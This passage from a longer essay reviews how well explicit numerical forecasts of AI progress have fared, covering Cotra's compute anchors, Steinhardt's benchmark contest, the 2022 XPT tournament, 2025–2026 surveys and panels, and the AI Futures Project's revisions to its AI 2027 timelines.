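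He also reports that putting the measured growth rates into a later model by Davidson, which built on Cotra's, gives AGI in about 2030. AGI could come later if shortages of money or electricity slow this growth, or if the anchors are still too low. Judging by the table, training runs have already passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, so most of its 5% weight should go to the other anchors.

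The evidence for Yudkowsky's view is mixed. No entirely new method has replaced neural networks, and AI has improved far beyond GPT-3, although developers have also changed how they train and run their models. But he argued that AGI would come before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or researchers would find better ones. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, and that the existing methods were the ones that advanced faster.

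Cotra reserved 10% probability for AI needing more computation than any anchor implied, and Davidson reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. Both reserves made the forecasts later, and neither forecast had an equivalent reserve for AI being easier than expected. Cotra also used single values for some of the growth rates, which Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticised in 2022 for making the model overconfident.

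She could have given the growth rates weights too. If we treat each anchor as an exact threshold, growth of 3.6-fold a year gives a 5% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2034, because training runs would have passed only the lifetime anchor. Growth of 10.7-fold gives 80%. A forecaster in 2020 who thought there was a one-in-five chance of the faster growth would have said

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20,

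or four times the forecast based on the slower growth alone.

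## How well explicit AI probabilities have done

Alexander could trace most of the error in Cotra's forecast to a single growth rate because she had written it down. Explicit numbers make mistakes easier to find, but this doesn't show that people who use them make fewer mistakes. Since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI and scored them, mostly on questions that took one to three years to resolve.

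### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to forecast AI's best scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether AI can recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for what each score would be on 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000.

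The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported an actual score of 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57% and AI scored 68%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Progress was slightly faster than expected on videos and slightly slower on altered images.

Luck partly explains why the MATH forecasts were so far off. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better, although AI would have been just as capable.

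Hypermind also limited how wide some ranges could be, but this doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026 using software with no such limit. AI reached the group's 75th percentile four years early. Eli Lifland, who had entered the contest, was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

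A reference class might have helped. A reader pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication, almost exactly as happened with MATH. The reader chose this example with hindsight, but a forecaster in 2021 could have looked up the first-year gains on twenty benchmarks and used them to set a wider range.

The forecasters still did better than Steinhardt. Their prediction of 52% on MATH by June 2025 had surprised him, and he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have expected even less progress. After the first results, he began registering his own forecasts (*AI forecasting two years in*). The best score had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy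 score on the MATH dataset*.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 of them experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-range forecasters tended to hold particular views about the long run.

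By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
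| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The participants had some warning, because Google's MATH result came out in the first month of the tournament. Metaculus forecasters also seem to have reacted weakly to that result. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post was surprised that the Metaculus date for an Olympiad gold medal had barely moved.

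These four misses are much less than four times as damaging to the superforecasters' record as one would be. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four events happening. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If a single breakthrough could cause all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake about AI that affected every answer.

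Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters' tendency to expect less change therefore made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

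Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Being able to take a median is a practical advantage of numerical forecasts over verbal ones such as "possible", "doubtful" or "a real concern".

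### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, produced better forecasts of benchmarks. It recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

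| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
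| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents underestimated revenue even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion.

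The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time would have scored.

An earlier analysis of Metaculus questions, published by Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, but that they had overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. Christiano's losing bets on driverless taxis were too optimistic. Because forecasters have erred in both directions, moving every AI forecast the same way wouldn't correct the errors.

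### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and superforecasters. Few of the panel's forecasts have resolved, but AI progress has already exceeded several of them.

In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 such problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The forecast for 2030 was still clearly too low.

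In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what AI's time horizon for 80% success would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

One of the panel's forecasts shows that a forecast can score well and still be badly wrong about timing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the 60% forecast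 gets a good Brier score of 0.16. But if the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 7% by September 2026, so the experts seem to have been roughly right that it would happen but to have thought it very unlikely this soon.

Other forecasts on the same subject were worse. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd, who was on the panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

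Todd scored many forecasts from the last 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He chose which forecasts to include, so another reviewer might rank the groups differently. He also agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The accuracy of AI executives is a poor reason to trust executives in general, since none of the eighteen forecasts about self-driving cars that Brooks could check had come true.

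The panel's forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. These dates are for when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. If an AI met the panel's definition in 2045 but took three years to convince most panelists, the correct date would be 2048.

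Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The panel's organisers described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose every panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and expects everyone to recognise it if it happens. Either 0% or 100% of them will then say "rapid", so a panelist asked for the most likely percentage should answer 0%, even though they believe the probability of rapid progress is 20%.

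### Revisions to AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has publicly revised its dates more often than most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later, so a reader who took 2027 as the group's median would have thought it expected AGI sooner than it did. Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

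| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| Early 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, Lifland's earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | The same | Slightly earlier again |
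| November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November revision is larger than it looks because replacing researchers is a harder milestone than replacing programmers.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their group's scenario against events. In February they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% came from grouping similar predictions before averaging. Counting each prediction separately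 gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

An error in a graph published with the scenario also complicated the grading. AI progressed on longer software tasks at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's model implied. People could discover the error only because the group had published both the graph and the model.

In August the group started to use new methods because it no longer had much trust in its old one, which predicted when AI would replace programmers by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for AI to replace them, or whether any would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

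Three months later, the group's model failed badly. From METR's findings about Anthropic, the group calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier and looked for the cause of the failure, but reached no firm conclusion.

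A surprise like this should lower confidence in the model as well as change the date. Suppose the group had thought there was a 10% chance that its model was badly wrong, and that a speed-up this large had a 20% chance of happening in that case. Using 4% for the chance if the model was sound, the probability that the model was badly wrong would rise to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.36.

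The 1.7 is itself uncertain, so the true update should be smaller.

Forecasters should change their dates when new evidence arrives, though critics sometimes treat such changes as a sign that the forecasts are worthless. Changes that always go the same way are more worrying. Nobody should be able to predict the direction of a good forecaster's next revision, because someone who says 50% today and expects to say 60% next month should say 60% now. Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, which passes this weak test. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over the past five years. This could be a run of real surprises, or forecasters may be reacting too slowly to each one.

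Passing the test doesn't mean the dates are accurate. None of the milestones in the table has resolved yet, and a median that moves by more than a year within a few months is not a precise guide.

### From short-range scores to 2050

On ordinary questions, groups of forecasters have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes research on about a million resolved questions from four platforms, with deadlines from hours to years away. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

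The evidence gets much weaker for distant dates. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Following the best short-range forecasters in either group would therefore have been almost no help in deciding between 2030 and 2050.

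One reason is that two people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects it to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how much a high score shows about AI's ability to do real work, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still be twenty years apart on AGI.

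More short-range questions won't solve this problem if they all measure the same thing, since fifty questions about test scores mostly show who understands test scores. Questions about whether firms reorganise, or whether AI can run a project for months without help, would be more informative about 2050, but they take longer to resolve and are harder to define. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

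AI forecasters may make it easier to study how accuracy declines. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and thinks researchers should find out how the systems' success declines on less familiar kinds, such as conditional forecasts. AI can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which would help measure accuracy over months or a few years, but forecasts about 2050 still can't be checked until then.

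### Comparing numbers with analogies

No published study seems to have compared explicit probabilities with forecasting by analogy on the same AI questions. Green and Armstrong tested analogies on conflicts, and Friedman and colleagues tested precise probabilities on world politics, so neither study shows which method works better for AI. Sarma and colleagues do not treat analogy as a separate method in their review, and they say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration.

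The existing record is also biased against people who give numbers, because their failures are easier to see. The superforecasters gave 2.3% to an event that happened three years later. Someone who wrote in 2022 that AI would "develop like electricity" has no comparable failure on record, since the phrase doesn't imply any particular result at the Mathematical Olympiad.

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would randomly assign forecasters to two groups and give both the same questions. One group would list past cases before answering, and the other would list possible futures and weight them. Both would state probabilities, so the test would compare two ways of producing them. The questions would need to include quantities that change slowly, such as the share of firms that use AI, as well as benchmarks. Otherwise the result might only show which method made people more optimistic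 during a period of fast progress.
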